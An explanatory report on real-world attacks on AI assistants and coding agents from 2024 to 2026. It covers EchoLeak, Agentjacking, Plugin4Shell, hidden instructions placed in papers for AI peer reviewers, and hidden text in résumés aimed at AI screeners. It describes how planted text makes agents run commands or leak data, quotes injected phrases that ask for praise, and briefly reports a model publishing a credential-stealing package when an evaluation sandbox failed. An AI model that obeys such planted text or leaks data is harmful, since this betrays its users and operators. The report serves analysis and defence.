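# Documented real-world attacks on AI assistants and coding agents, 2024 to 2026

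## What counts as exploitation in the wild

An AI assistant is a product that uses a language model to answer questions or act on a user's requests. Since 2024, outsiders have tried to turn such products against the people who use or operate them. Some hide instructions in a document that an AI system will read. Others tamper with software that developers install, or break into a computer and give orders to the AI tools there. Many want passwords or money, but some are authors or job applicants who only want a better verdict from an automated reviewer.

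It is hard to say how often these attacks work, because researchers regularly publish new ways to fool AI systems, journalists sometimes report the demonstrations as attacks, and many of the companies that find the weaknesses also sell protection against them. In computer security, an attack is "in the wild" when someone has planted or used it against live systems, without the operator's consent and not as a researcher's demonstration. Applying that definition takes some knowledge of how the attacks work.

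### Why text can act as a command

A language model takes in one sequence of text and produces a continuation. That sequence contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and whatever the system has fetched to answer it, such as a web page, an email or a code file. The product labels these parts, and training teaches the model to give some of them more weight than others. But the labels are also input, and the learned weighting is only a tendency that nothing enforces. The model may therefore follow a sentence in an email that is phrased as a command.

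Databases once had a similar weakness. A visitor to a website could type database commands into a form, and the database would run them. Programmers dealt with this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text only as data. They can't do the same with language models, which receive instructions and data through the same channel.

Prompt injection is text written by an attacker that an AI system reads as data but may follow as an instruction. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves the text in material that the system will read later. The victim only has to make an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary of the week's mail when one of the messages contains the attacker's text.

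Coding agents cannot reliably distinguish the data they read from instructions to act. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) slightly overstates the problem when it says that they cannot tell the two apart and that this is a limitation of the models themselves. Models ignore many planted instructions, and even Tenet's own attack, one of the more effective on record, failed about 15% of the time. Defenders are still at risk, because an attacker who can send the same text to thousands of targets does not need it to work on all of them.

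The damage from a successful injection depends on what the system can do. A chatbot without tools can give a bad answer, while an AI agent can use tools to run commands, send messages or move money. A coding agent is an AI agent that reads, writes and runs code. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that such an agent can typically change files, run commands, install packages, load other people's add-ons and, in some set-ups, reach the network, all with the developer's identity and privileges. The computer treats a command that the agent runs for an attacker like any other command from that developer, so defences that look for unauthorised behaviour have trouble with these attacks.

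There is a well-known rule of thumb for when reading turns into theft. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls it the "lethal trifecta": the system has access to private data, it takes in text that an attacker may have written, and it has some way of sending data out. Remove any one of these and the theft fails. (The rule is about stealing data. An agent that can delete files or make payments can do harm without the full set.)

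### The software around a coding agent

Several of the attacks since 2024 went through the machinery that programmers use to share code, and that machinery needs a short explanation.

Programmers write only part of the code in their products. They download the rest from package registries, which are public stores of reusable code such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Anyone can open an account and publish there. A package may include an install script, a small program that runs automatically during installation, before the developer has used the package and usually before anyone has read its code. Packages also depend on other packages, so a developer who installs one may get dozens. An attacker who takes over one popular package can therefore reach many people who have never heard of it. An attack that reaches its victims through software they already trust and install is called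 a supply-chain attack.

A build pipeline is the automated service that tests a project's code and publishes new versions. It often holds the project's publishing credentials, and anyone who obtains them can send their own code to every user as an update. Some projects now run AI agents inside the pipeline, for example to sort incoming bug reports, which anyone can submit if the project is public.

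AI agents can use add-ons such as MCP servers, skills and plugins. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent extra tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, which The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes as the standard that lets agents pull in outside tools. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to do a particular task, and a plugin is a package of such extensions. An add-on can bring in an attacker's text, and it can also expand what the agent can do after reading it. The text and the ability to act on it need not come from the same add-on. For example, a server that only fetches error reports becomes dangerous when the agent reading them can also run commands.

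### Demonstrations, criminals' own AI and other people's AI

Counts of AI attacks tend to combine three different things. In a proof of concept, researchers show that an attack is possible in a setting they control. In AI-assisted crime, attackers use their own AI system, for example to write phishing emails or look for flaws in a victim's software. That system does what its user wants, and the victim may not own any AI. In the exploitation of deployed AI, attackers turn a system that somebody else runs against its user or operator. This report covers the third category, and most borderline cases can be settled by asking whose AI the attacker used. For example, an attacker who breaks into a laptop by ordinary means and then gives orders to the coding agent installed there is exploiting the victim's AI, even without planting a hidden instruction for the model.

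Trent's article on why coding agents are risky covers a flaw that researchers found, criminal campaigns that used malicious skills, and an incident in which nobody was attacking the model. The AI company Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 had published a credential-stealing package during a security evaluation whose isolation had failed. All three cases are relevant to the article's subject, but the article can't be used as a count of attacks.

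Demonstrations cause most of the confusion, and three of the best-known ones differ in instructive ways.

In 2025 Aim Labs, a security firm's research group, demonstrated an attack called EchoLeak on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. An outsider could take data from Copilot by sending the victim an email, and the victim did not have to click on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, reports that Copilot took in the email as background material for an answer, and the email's instructions caused it to put private information into an image's address. The image then loaded automatically, which sent the information out through a Microsoft service. The attack got past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections, its removal of suspect links and its restrictions on outside addresses. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the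 US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. These scores measure how bad exploitation would be, not whether it happened.

By every available account, EchoLeak was not exploited in the wild, and the only people known to have used it are those who found it. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, according to Willison, and Microsoft fixed it before the details came out in June. Microsoft said that bad actors had not accessed users' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. On 14 June, three days after disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation in the flaw's public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft is best placed to know, because Copilot runs on its servers. It also has the most to lose from a different answer, but no evidence contradicts its account. The case study's full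 title calls EchoLeak the "first real-world" exploit of its type, which is true in the sense that the flaw was in a real product. The headline of SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* could leave a hurried reader thinking that a theft had taken place.

"Agentjacking", which Tenet published on 9 June 2026, is a much more borderline case. The attack uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Anyone can submit a report, because websites include the necessary key in their public code so that visitors' browsers can send one. Tenet's researchers submitted fake errors containing a false "resolution" in the style of Sentry's own advice. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with the open errors, the agent fetched the fake one through Sentry's MCP server and ran the command in it, which downloaded a test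 package belonging to Tenet. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

Telling the agents in advance to distrust outside data did not stop them. In an interview with TechSpective (2026), Barak Sternberg of Tenet attributed this to the agent reaching the fix through its own investigation, so that it does not apply the warning about external sources. This explanation is plausible, but the interview describes no experiment that tests it against alternatives.

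The press widely reported two numbers from this research. The first is the 2,388 organisations Tenet found whose Sentry keys would accept a fake error. These organisations are in danger only if their developers also connect a coding agent to Sentry and let it run commands. The second number is more serious. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, AI assistants at more than 100 organisations ran the test code, including one at a technology company worth about $250 billion. Tenet calls this "controlled testing", while Muncaster writes of "real-world targets". Both descriptions seem fair. If those companies had not agreed to take part, the only difference for them between the test and an attack was what the package did once it was running.

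Agentjacking still counts as a proof of concept, because researchers carried it out as a demonstration. TechSpective's interview, ten weeks after publication, describes Tenet's own test and no use by attackers. Other accounts were less precise. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* describes the technique as "successfully compromising" several Fortune 500 companies, and Tenet's own post describes how easily agents can be hijacked "in the wild". The lack of reported attacks is also less reassuring than it was with EchoLeak, since the weakness stayed open. The Next Web reports that Sentry acknowledged the problem but called it "technically not defensible" and added only a filter for one specific string.

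Plugin4Shell, which the security company AIR published on 17 September 2026, is a flaw in how coding agents install plugins. It involves no prompt injection. Plugin marketplaces guard against tampering by "pinning" each plugin to one exact, reviewed version of its code. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository, where its code is kept, could deliver different code while the installation still looked correct. The attacker could be a plugin author who turned malicious or someone with a stolen account (Digital Matters, *Plugin4Shell*, 2026). The fix is a single added check (Constantin, *Plugin4Shell*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had added it by the time AIR published, but Microsoft had not. Google was retiring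 Gemini CLI and left it unfixed.

There is less evidence about whether attackers used this flaw than there is for EchoLeak. Trent, writing more than five weeks after disclosure, lists real attacks in the same article but for this flaw mentions only AIR's own proof-of-concept exploits. On 6 October Digital Matters could find no vendor advisory and no entry for the flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so there was no official record where an agency could note whether it had been exploited.

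### Planted, reached, obeyed, harmed

Once demonstrations are excluded, the main distinction between attacks is how far each one got. Four levels of evidence are enough for most purposes, and each level requires the one before it. The examples below are invented.

| Level | What the evidence shows | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | The attack existed | A dishonest shop hides a line in its web page telling AI shopping assistants to recommend it. |
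| Reached | An AI system processed it | An assistant comparing kettles loads the page, hidden line included, and recommends a different shop. |
| Obeyed | The system did what the attack asked | The assistant recommends the dishonest shop because of the hidden line. |
| Harmed | Damage followed | The user pays the shop, and no kettle arrives. |

The evidence gets scarcer towards the bottom of the table. Anyone with a search tool can find planted text, but confirming that a working AI system processed it usually requires the operator's logs, which outsiders seldom see. "Obeyed" is harder still to establish, because it requires evidence that the text caused the system's behaviour. An assistant that recommended the dishonest shop's kettle might have done so anyway because it was the cheapest. A survey that finds thousands of pages with hidden instructions is therefore evidence of thousands of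 attempts, but not of any successes. The lack of reported obedience is also only weak evidence that systems did not obey, because a successful injection may leave nothing that the user would notice.

Agentjacking shows why the levels cannot replace the question of who was behind an attack. Tenet planted fake errors that reached working agents, and the agents obeyed them. The attack went further on those three levels than most real attacks, but it was still a demonstration.

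Another useful question is whether the attack would have worked without the AI. For example, a poisoned package might contain an install script that copies the victim's passwords, along with a request for any coding agent on the machine to look for more. If the agent refuses, the script still steals the passwords. A headline would very likely attribute the theft to the attack on the agent, but the install script caused it.

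The three demonstrations give different results on this test. EchoLeak depended completely on Copilot, since an email cannot search a victim's files by itself. Agentjacking depended heavily but not completely on the agent. A tired developer might also have followed the false advice, though a person would have had some chance of questioning why an error report included instructions to install something. Plugin4Shell needed the agents' installer but would have worked equally well without a language model. Dependence is often a matter of degree, since an AI system may make an attack possible or may only save the attacker some time.

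### How far to trust each kind of source

The best evidence is a public artefact or transaction record, such as a malicious package, a change in a public code repository, or a blockchain transfer, because anyone can examine it directly. But it can prove less than it appears to. A malicious file shows only that somebody planted an attack, and a transfer shows that money moved but not why the agent moved it.

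The next source of evidence is the operator's post-mortem, the account that the affected company publishes after an attack. The operator has the logs, so it is often the only party that can say whether an attack reached the system and what the system did. But it also has a reason to play down damage, because it wants to keep its customers, so a post-mortem that admits damage is more persuasive than one that denies it. A denial is more credible when it gives dates and describes what the company checked.

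Below that is a security firm's telemetry, the data its products and servers collect. Telemetry can cover far more than one operator's logs, but outsiders can rarely check it, and the firm decides what to count as an attack. Tenet's figure of more than 100 organisations is much like telemetry as evidence. It is specific and believable, but it rests on the company's word.

An attacker's own claim ranks last as evidence. People who sell stolen data or want a reputation have strong reasons to exaggerate, so their claims are mainly useful as hints about where to look. This ranking is only a starting point, because matching telemetry from two unconnected firms may be stronger evidence than a vague post-mortem.

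Much of the public record comes from companies with something to sell. Tenet, which Muncaster notes specialises in securing AI agents, concluded that agentjacking can now be caught only in the running agent. In its report on Plugin4Shell, AIR mentions that users of two of its products were unaffected. PointGuard AI's *Agentjacking Shows Coding Agents Can Take the Bait* gives Tenet's demonstration an incident scorecard and recommends PointGuard's own control software.

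Two of the biggest AI companies changed their products after AIR's report, and Digital Matters found the matching change in Codex's public release notes, which supports the findings. But AIR's interest shows in its wording. Its headline uses "millions of agents affected" to mean that the agents had the flaw. The company also says it "seized control" of more than 26,000 agents in an earlier experiment, using a malicious skill that its own staff had written. Such figures are useful for showing how many systems were open to an attack, but they don't show how many an attacker has used.

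### What the incident registers record

Public registers of AI incidents use different criteria for inclusion, and they differ in particular on whether to include failed attempts.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that labels events as either incidents or hazards. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* explains that the event was an incident because the theft of tokens had caused actual harm. By that reasoning, a failed attack would be a hazard at most. However, an AI system wrote the explanation, and the OECD warns readers not to take the monitor's content as its official view.

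The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI going wrong, is more inclusive. It holds Dark Reading's *And Now Malware That Tells AI to Ignore It?* (2025), an article about Skynet, a malware sample whose message to AI analysis tools had no effect on any model its finders tried. Skynet is also in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. PromptRiskDB's copy of that case, *Malware Prototype with Embedded Prompt Injection*, labels it an "Incident" and divides the attack into eight steps, but notes that the injection failed and the stolen files never left the machine. Including failed attempts is reasonable for a catalogue of techniques, since defenders can learn from them. But "incident" can then mean anything from a planted message that no model obeyed to a six-figure theft, so counting a register's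 entries doesn't show how many AI systems attackers have successfully manipulated.

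## Hidden instructions to AI peer reviewers

Journals and scientific conferences choose papers by peer review, in which a few experts comment on each submission, score it and recommend accepting or rejecting it. In computer science, the big annual conferences carry as much weight as journals, and the leading ones in machine learning (ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS) each attract thousands of submissions. Reviewers are unpaid, and some now give the paper to an AI assistant and submit its output as their review, often against the conference's rules. Some authors have responded by hiding instructions to the assistant in their papers, as job applicants have done in their résumés.

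The practice became widely known in July 2025 through *'Positive review only'* (2025), an investigation by the news outlet Nikkei Asia. Its reporters found hidden instructions in 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) on arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University, the National University of Singapore, and Columbia and the University of Washington in the United States.

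The instructions were in white type on a white page, or in type too small to notice. A person wouldn't see them, but software that extracts the file's text picks them up like any other words. They were one to three sentences long, and asked for a favourable review or told the AI system to leave out the paper's faults. One asked it to recommend the paper for its rigour and exceptional novelty.

### How many papers

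A week later Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, repeated the search, using a web search for typical phrases restricted to arXiv. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports 18 papers with hidden prompts, one more than Nikkei found. Ten asked for a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three contained an outline for the whole review, listing strengths to praise and trivial faults to mention, presumably to make the review look balanced.

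The same searches found nothing on SSRN, PsyArXiv, bioRxiv or medRxiv, which serve the social sciences, psychology, biology and medicine. A search of Google Scholar found no cases in published, peer-reviewed papers. Lin suggests that the tactic had not yet spread beyond computer science, or that it needs that field's technical knowledge. Hidden text may also be easier to find on arXiv, which encourages authors to upload the source files from which they produce a paper. Anyone can download these files and read the text that is hidden in the finished paper.

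Lin presents the 18 as a lower bound, and the true number is surely well above it. A phrase search finds only the phrases the searcher thinks of. It also misses papers that had a hidden instruction in the copy sent to a conference but not in the version posted publicly, because the author removed it first. In *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the computer scientist Nil Mamano notes that the affected papers he looked at had later versions without the text. They were found only because arXiv keeps old versions.

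Seven of the 18 papers contained the same hidden instruction, word for word, so many authors were probably copying from each other. One author told Mamano that the idea came from a post on X. Where the authors got the instruction is relevant to how harshly to judge them. In the first version of his paper, Lin called the practice a form of research misconduct and inferred an intent to manipulate. In the published version, from July 2026, he calls it a "questionable research practice", a milder category that leaves intent open.

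### The defence that it was a trap

Some authors said they had done nothing wrong. A Waseda professor who co-wrote one of the papers told Nikkei Asia that the text was a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Many conferences ban AI reviewing, so on this view the text could affect only reviewers who were already breaking the rules. An anonymous author interviewed by Mamano compared it to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who has been stealing it. An earlier paper by this author was not accepted after it received what looked like a purely AI-written review, although the other two reviewers leaned towards acceptance. The reviewer never answered follow-up questions.

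But an instruction to praise the paper does not work as a trap, because it rewards the author when a reviewer breaks the rules. A glowing review from a chatbot looks much like one from an enthusiastic human, so the author would have no proof that the reviewer used AI and no reason to complain. Neither Nikkei's article nor Mamano's interview mentions an author who used the text to report a reviewer. Satoshi Tanaka, an expert on research integrity at Kyoto Pharmaceutical University, called the Waseda professor's explanation a "poor excuse", according to infoDOCKET's *Hidden AI Prompts in Academic Papers Spark Concern About Research Integrity* (2025).

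The defence is even weaker where AI reviewing is allowed. Lin reports that AAAI, another large AI conference, began giving every paper an official AI-written review alongside the human ones in its 2026 edition. An instruction to give praise, hidden in a paper submitted there, would reach the conference's own AI system even if no human reviewer was lazy.

A real trap would use text that reveals AI use without helping the author. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three aims of hidden text: to win a good review, to make the AI system refuse the job, or to make it leave a mark that proves it wrote the review. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) develops the third in detail. The organiser picks a phrase at random from a large set, such as a made-up citation, and hides an instruction to include it in the review. If the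 phrase turns up, the organiser can calculate how unlikely it is that a human chose it by chance. This calculation doesn't rely on assumptions about how people write, which cause errors in ordinary detectors of AI text.

In their tests, an average of 98.6% of AI-written reviews included the made-up citation, and more than 94% of marked reviews kept the mark after another model paraphrased them. Lin cites the 98.6% as the success rate of hidden instructions in general, which is misleading in a discussion of hidden instructions to praise a paper, because the figure measures only how often models inserted a harmless mark.

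Mamano asked the anonymous author about neutral wording. The author had not considered it at the time, and worried that a reviewer would notice the effect of an odd instruction and work around it. That objection is fair for text that makes the chatbot produce a recipe, but not for a phrase that blends into the review.

### What the universities and conferences did

The KAIST associate professor who co-wrote one of the papers called the hidden text inappropriate and said the paper, due to appear at ICML that month, would be withdrawn. KAIST said it had not known about the practice and did not tolerate it, and promised guidelines on AI use. The only comment Nikkei Asia quotes from Waseda is the professor's defence.

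ICML responded on 11 July 2025. Its *Publication Ethics* page now states that hiding text to get a favourable review from an AI model is scientific misconduct, even though reviewers that year were forbidden to use such models. The page compares this to bribery, where an author who offers a bribe is at fault even though reviewers are not supposed to take one. It explicitly permits hidden text intended to detect AI use.

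By then ICML had chosen its 2025 papers. A preliminary check found "a handful" of accepted papers with hidden instructions. The organisers kept these papers in the programme because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably made travel arrangements. However, they contacted the authors and reported them to ICML's oversight committee and board.

The author in Blog of the APA later had a paper desk-rejected (rejected without a full review) for "scientific misconduct", although the conference's written policy did not yet mention hidden text. ICLR introduced a written rule on hidden text for its 2026 conference. ICLR (2026) reports 779 desk rejections among 19,525 submissions, but that total covers procedural and content violations of every kind. In September 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) noted guidelines in South Korea that ban hidden prompts.

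### Conferences set their own traps

ICML itself used the detection method in 2026, as its organisers describe in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). Some reviewers worked under a policy that banned AI models completely, while others could use them to understand a paper and polish a review. Everyone under the ban had either asked for it or said that either policy was fine.

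The organisers then put hidden text in every submitted paper, instructing any AI model that read the file to use two specific phrases in its review. They drew the phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing a particular pair was less than one in ten billion. They searched for the phrases in reviews by people under the ban, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text.

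The ICML organisers caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. Of these reviewers, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", who were reviewing in connection with their own papers, and ICML desk-rejected all 497 of those papers, about 2% of its submissions. (The announcement originally tied the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, but the organisers corrected this on 26 March.) The organisers also deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. They estimated the probability that they had wrongly flagged even one review at 0.0001.

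These 795 reviews are the best field evidence that AI systems in real use will follow instructions hidden in a paper. The trap was itself an indirect prompt injection, regardless of its purpose. The count probably understates how many reviews broke the ban on AI use, because the method mainly catches people who upload the file and paste the answer, and it was publicly known for almost the whole review period. The 795 were about 1% of all ICML reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI, so the share among those under the ban was higher.

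The result still doesn't show that a request for praise would have worked as well. A model may be more likely to resist a request to ignore a paper's faults than one to include two odd phrases, because only the first conflicts with what the reviewer asked for.

NeurIPS set a similar trap in 2026, and The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports objections from its reviewers. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, said that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on. When he converted a paper to another file format, the hidden text became visible, and he rejected the paper because he thought its authors had written the text. He reversed the rejection after finding hidden text in a second paper. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and helped develop the detection method, said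 he had hardly ever seen such strong support for anything in peer review.

Later surveys could repeat Auer's mistake. Before organisers set these traps, hidden text addressed to an AI reviewer suggested that the paper's author had put it there. A search for such text in copies of 2026 ICML or NeurIPS papers will now also find the organisers' instructions, and researchers would have to read each instruction to tell who added it.

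### Do AI reviewers obey requests for praise?

The evidence on whether hidden instructions work comes from experiments in which a model reviews the same papers with and without one. The wording found on arXiv had little effect in early tests. Collu and colleagues tried one of those instructions on OpenAI's GPT-4o, using two papers that ICLR had rejected and five reviews of each version. The average rating out of 10 rose from 8.3 to 8.7 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. The model still listed weaknesses, although the instruction told it not to. Instructions the researchers wrote themselves were generally more successful. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) tested wording like that found on arXiv in 1,441 papers, and the average rating rose by only about 0.35, to 7.21.

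Four other experiments found larger effects. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) compared text asking for high scores with text asking for low ones. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, 2026) added flaws to a medical paper to test whether the models would still catch them. *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) always asked for the opposite of the model's first verdict. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested the widest range of models.

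| Experiment | AI models | Papers | Effect of text asking for a good review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keuper | Ten, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,000 submissions to ICLR 2024 | Share of papers rated for acceptance rose from 54% to 100% with GPT-5-mini and from 94% to 100% with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Choi and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku | One urology paper in four versions | Average score out of 5 rose from 2.50 to 5.00, from 3.14 to 4.85 and from 4.00 to 4.99 |
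| Tomazini and colleagues | GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Opus 4 | 180 medical manuscripts | 58 of 77 initial recommendations to reject changed |
| Li and colleagues | Twelve from five developers | 898 submissions to ICLR and NeurIPS | Share of lower-rated papers lifted to 8 or more out of 10: 63–71% with Gemini models, under 5% with GPT-5.4, under 8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 |

Many AI reviewers already score papers so generously that hidden text asking for praise can make little difference. Human reviewers gave 43% of the papers in Keuper's study a score on the accepting side, while six of the ten models did so for at least 85% without any hidden text. Hidden text asking for low scores is therefore a better test of whether models follow hidden instructions, and it cut acceptance to zero in five models. Results for three others barely changed with either instruction, but these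 models often returned scores that did not exist on the form, so they may simply have been bad at following instructions.

The best-known figure from Tomazini and colleagues is that hidden text changed the recommendation in 84.4% of 720 cases. The models' generosity distorts this figure too. They had accepted most manuscripts at first, so 643 of the cases tested text asking for rejection, which no author would plant in their own paper. In the other 77, text asking for acceptance worked about 75% of the time. Warning the model about hidden recommendations made little difference over all 720 cases, as the researchers conclude, but it cut the success rate of text asking for acceptance to about 40% (31 of 77). Both success rates for acceptance text are rough because they come from only 77 cases.

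Li and colleagues found that resistance to hidden instructions depended more on a model's developer than on its age. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in May 2026, followed the instructions about as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash from a year earlier, while OpenAI's newer models mostly gave the same scores with the hidden text as without it. Even with GPT-5.4, about a third of the lower-rated papers received fewer negative remarks when the hidden text was present. This result is hard to interpret without knowing how many papers received more negative remarks, since two reviews of the same paper can differ anyway. Most of the models in these experiments were small or have since been replaced, so the rates may not hold for the models reviewers use now.

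The effect of hidden praise may also depend on what the reviewer asks for. In Lin's own trial, it had no effect when the reviewer asked for critical comments. But Choi and colleagues found that a stricter request failed to protect two of their three models. They also found that hidden praise reduced the share of reviews in which the models spotted every planted flaw from 18.9% to 8.5%.

The hidden text must also reach the model, and most experiments ensure that it does. When Keuper uploaded test files to the public chat services in 2025, ChatGPT read the white text but Gemini did not, apparently because Gemini worked from an image of the page. This would have accidentally protected a reviewer who gave Gemini a PDF, although Gemini did read white text in the Word files that Tomazini and colleagues uploaded. Authors can also influence AI reviewers without hiding anything. Gal (2026) reports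 in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that rewording the abstract alone raised ratings by about one point out of 10.

### Later cases, and whether any real review changed

No comprehensive count has replaced Lin's, and *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (September 2026) still gives the 18 preprints as its audit figure. Such prompts have also appeared in published papers, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reported in November 2026. Taylor & Francis retracted one of these papers, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that the paper had appeared in a biomechanics journal and that its five authors, from Northeast Forestry University in China, confirmed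 they had inserted the text. Despite that headline, the case does not show that the prompt swayed a review. The evidence that hidden prompts can do so comes from experiments.

Nobody has publicly shown that an author's hidden text changed a real review, let alone an acceptance. The retracted paper and ICML's handful in 2025 all passed peer review, but they might have passed without the hidden text. Proof would require the reviewer's conversation with the AI assistant, or a confession. Reviewers are usually anonymous, and one who broke the rules has good reason to keep quiet.

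Even so, some of this text probably reached an AI system. Rao and colleagues cite an estimate that reviewers had AI help with at least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024. If such reviews were spread evenly, a paper with four reviewers would have about an even chance of getting at least one. Some of those reviewers will only have asked a chatbot to polish their own comments, which does not require uploading the paper, so the chance that hidden text reached a model is lower for any single paper, but it is considerable across 18 or more. If hidden text did improve a review, that review would still be one of several, and the people making the final decision could overrule it.

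## Hidden instructions to AI résumé screeners

Job applicants hide text in their résumés, usually in white type on a white page, much as researchers hid it in papers in the peer-review cases. Employers openly buy software to screen applicants, whereas reviewers who give a paper to a chatbot often break a rule. Fortune (2024) reported on an October 2024 Resume Builder survey in which half of the companies already used AI in hiring and 70% planned to by the end of 2025.

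### Where hidden text can make a difference

Employers that receive many applications usually manage them in an applicant tracking system, a program that stores résumés and helps recruiters search and sort them. The University of Virginia's *How to Get Hired When AI Does the Screening* gives Workday, Oracle HCM and Greenhouse as examples. The program first extracts the text from the uploaded file, including any hidden words. Many systems then sort the text into fields such as skills, work experience and education. Software filters or ranks the candidates against the job description. It may look for keywords, calculate how similar the résumé is to the job description, or ask a language model for a rating or summary. A recruiter then looks at the candidates near the top.

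A hidden instruction can only work if a language model reads it. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that parsing a résumé into fields such as skills, jobs and degrees often prevents this, because an instruction to hire someone fits none of them and is probably discarded. Hidden keywords survive parsing better. The word "Python" in white type goes into the skills field like any other skill, and the ranking software counts it.

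Hidden instructions are more likely to work when the model receives the résumé's whole text, such as when a recruiter pastes it into a chatbot. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes a particularly vulnerable design in which the software extracts everything in the file, including parts that no reader would see, and places it directly after the employer's instructions.

Hidden text can also expose the applicant. HCM Technology Report's *Candidates unpack an old hack to get around AI* points out that some systems copy parts of the résumé into an application form, where the hidden text appears in ordinary type.

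### Keywords came before instructions

Applicants were hiding keywords in résumés long before language models existed. HCM Technology Report traces the practice back decades, to when job boards first became popular. In *Hacking AI Resume Screening with Text in a White Font*, Schneier (August 2023) described it as a trick against simple pattern matching in which the applicant copies relevant keywords, or the whole job advertisement, into the résumé in white text.

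Hidden instructions to a language model are newer than hidden keywords. The security company Kaspersky found some in résumés in 2024, and recruiters say the tactic spread quickly in 2025. Hidden keywords contain no instructions, so they are not prompt injection in the usual sense, but Zhang and colleagues count both as prompt injection and call the keywords "data injection". Most published figures combine the two.

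### How common it is

The best-known figures come from ManpowerGroup, the largest staffing firm in the United States, and Greenhouse, whose hiring software processes some 300 million applications a year. The New York Times reported them in October 2025, and The Star reprinted the article as *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). A month later, Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025) added a survey of job seekers, recruiters and hiring managers.

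The largest published count of résumés containing hidden instructions appeared in 2026 and covers résumés up to December 2025. Zhang and colleagues worked with the recruitment company hireEZ to examine résumés from its candidate-matching product and from employers' applicant tracking systems. Their software searched for text that was tiny, matched the background colour or was otherwise almost invisible. A language model then classified each hidden passage by whether it attempted manipulation.

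| Who counted | What they counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManpowerGroup | Résumés with hidden text | Résumés it scans with AI, about a million a year | About 100,000 a year (10%) |
| Greenhouse | Résumés containing "a trick" | Résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 | 1% (estimate) |
| Greenhouse | Job seekers who said they use hidden text | 1,200 in the US | 41% |
| Greenhouse | Hiring managers who said they had caught hidden prompts | US hiring managers, part of a group of 665 that included recruiters | 22% |
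| Zhang and colleagues | Résumés with hidden keywords or instructions | 196,682 résumés, 2019–2025 | 2,030 (1%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Résumés with hidden instructions | The same 196,682 | About 140 (0.07%) |

The last row is calculated from the share of flagged résumés that contained instructions, which Zhang and colleagues give as 9.5% in one dataset and 4.3% in the other. That is roughly one résumé in 1,400. The other flagged résumés contained lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Duke University's article about the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), describes the whole 1% as containing hidden instructions, which overstates the number more than tenfold.

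Zhang and colleagues' 1% figure could be slightly too high or much too low, although they call it a conservative lower bound. After checking samples by hand, they estimated that about one flag in seven was wrong, often because of decorative text or watermark fragments. They also checked 100 résumés that had passed both their main detector and a second one, and found nothing hidden, but a sample of 100 cannot rule out that the detectors missed another 1% or 2%.

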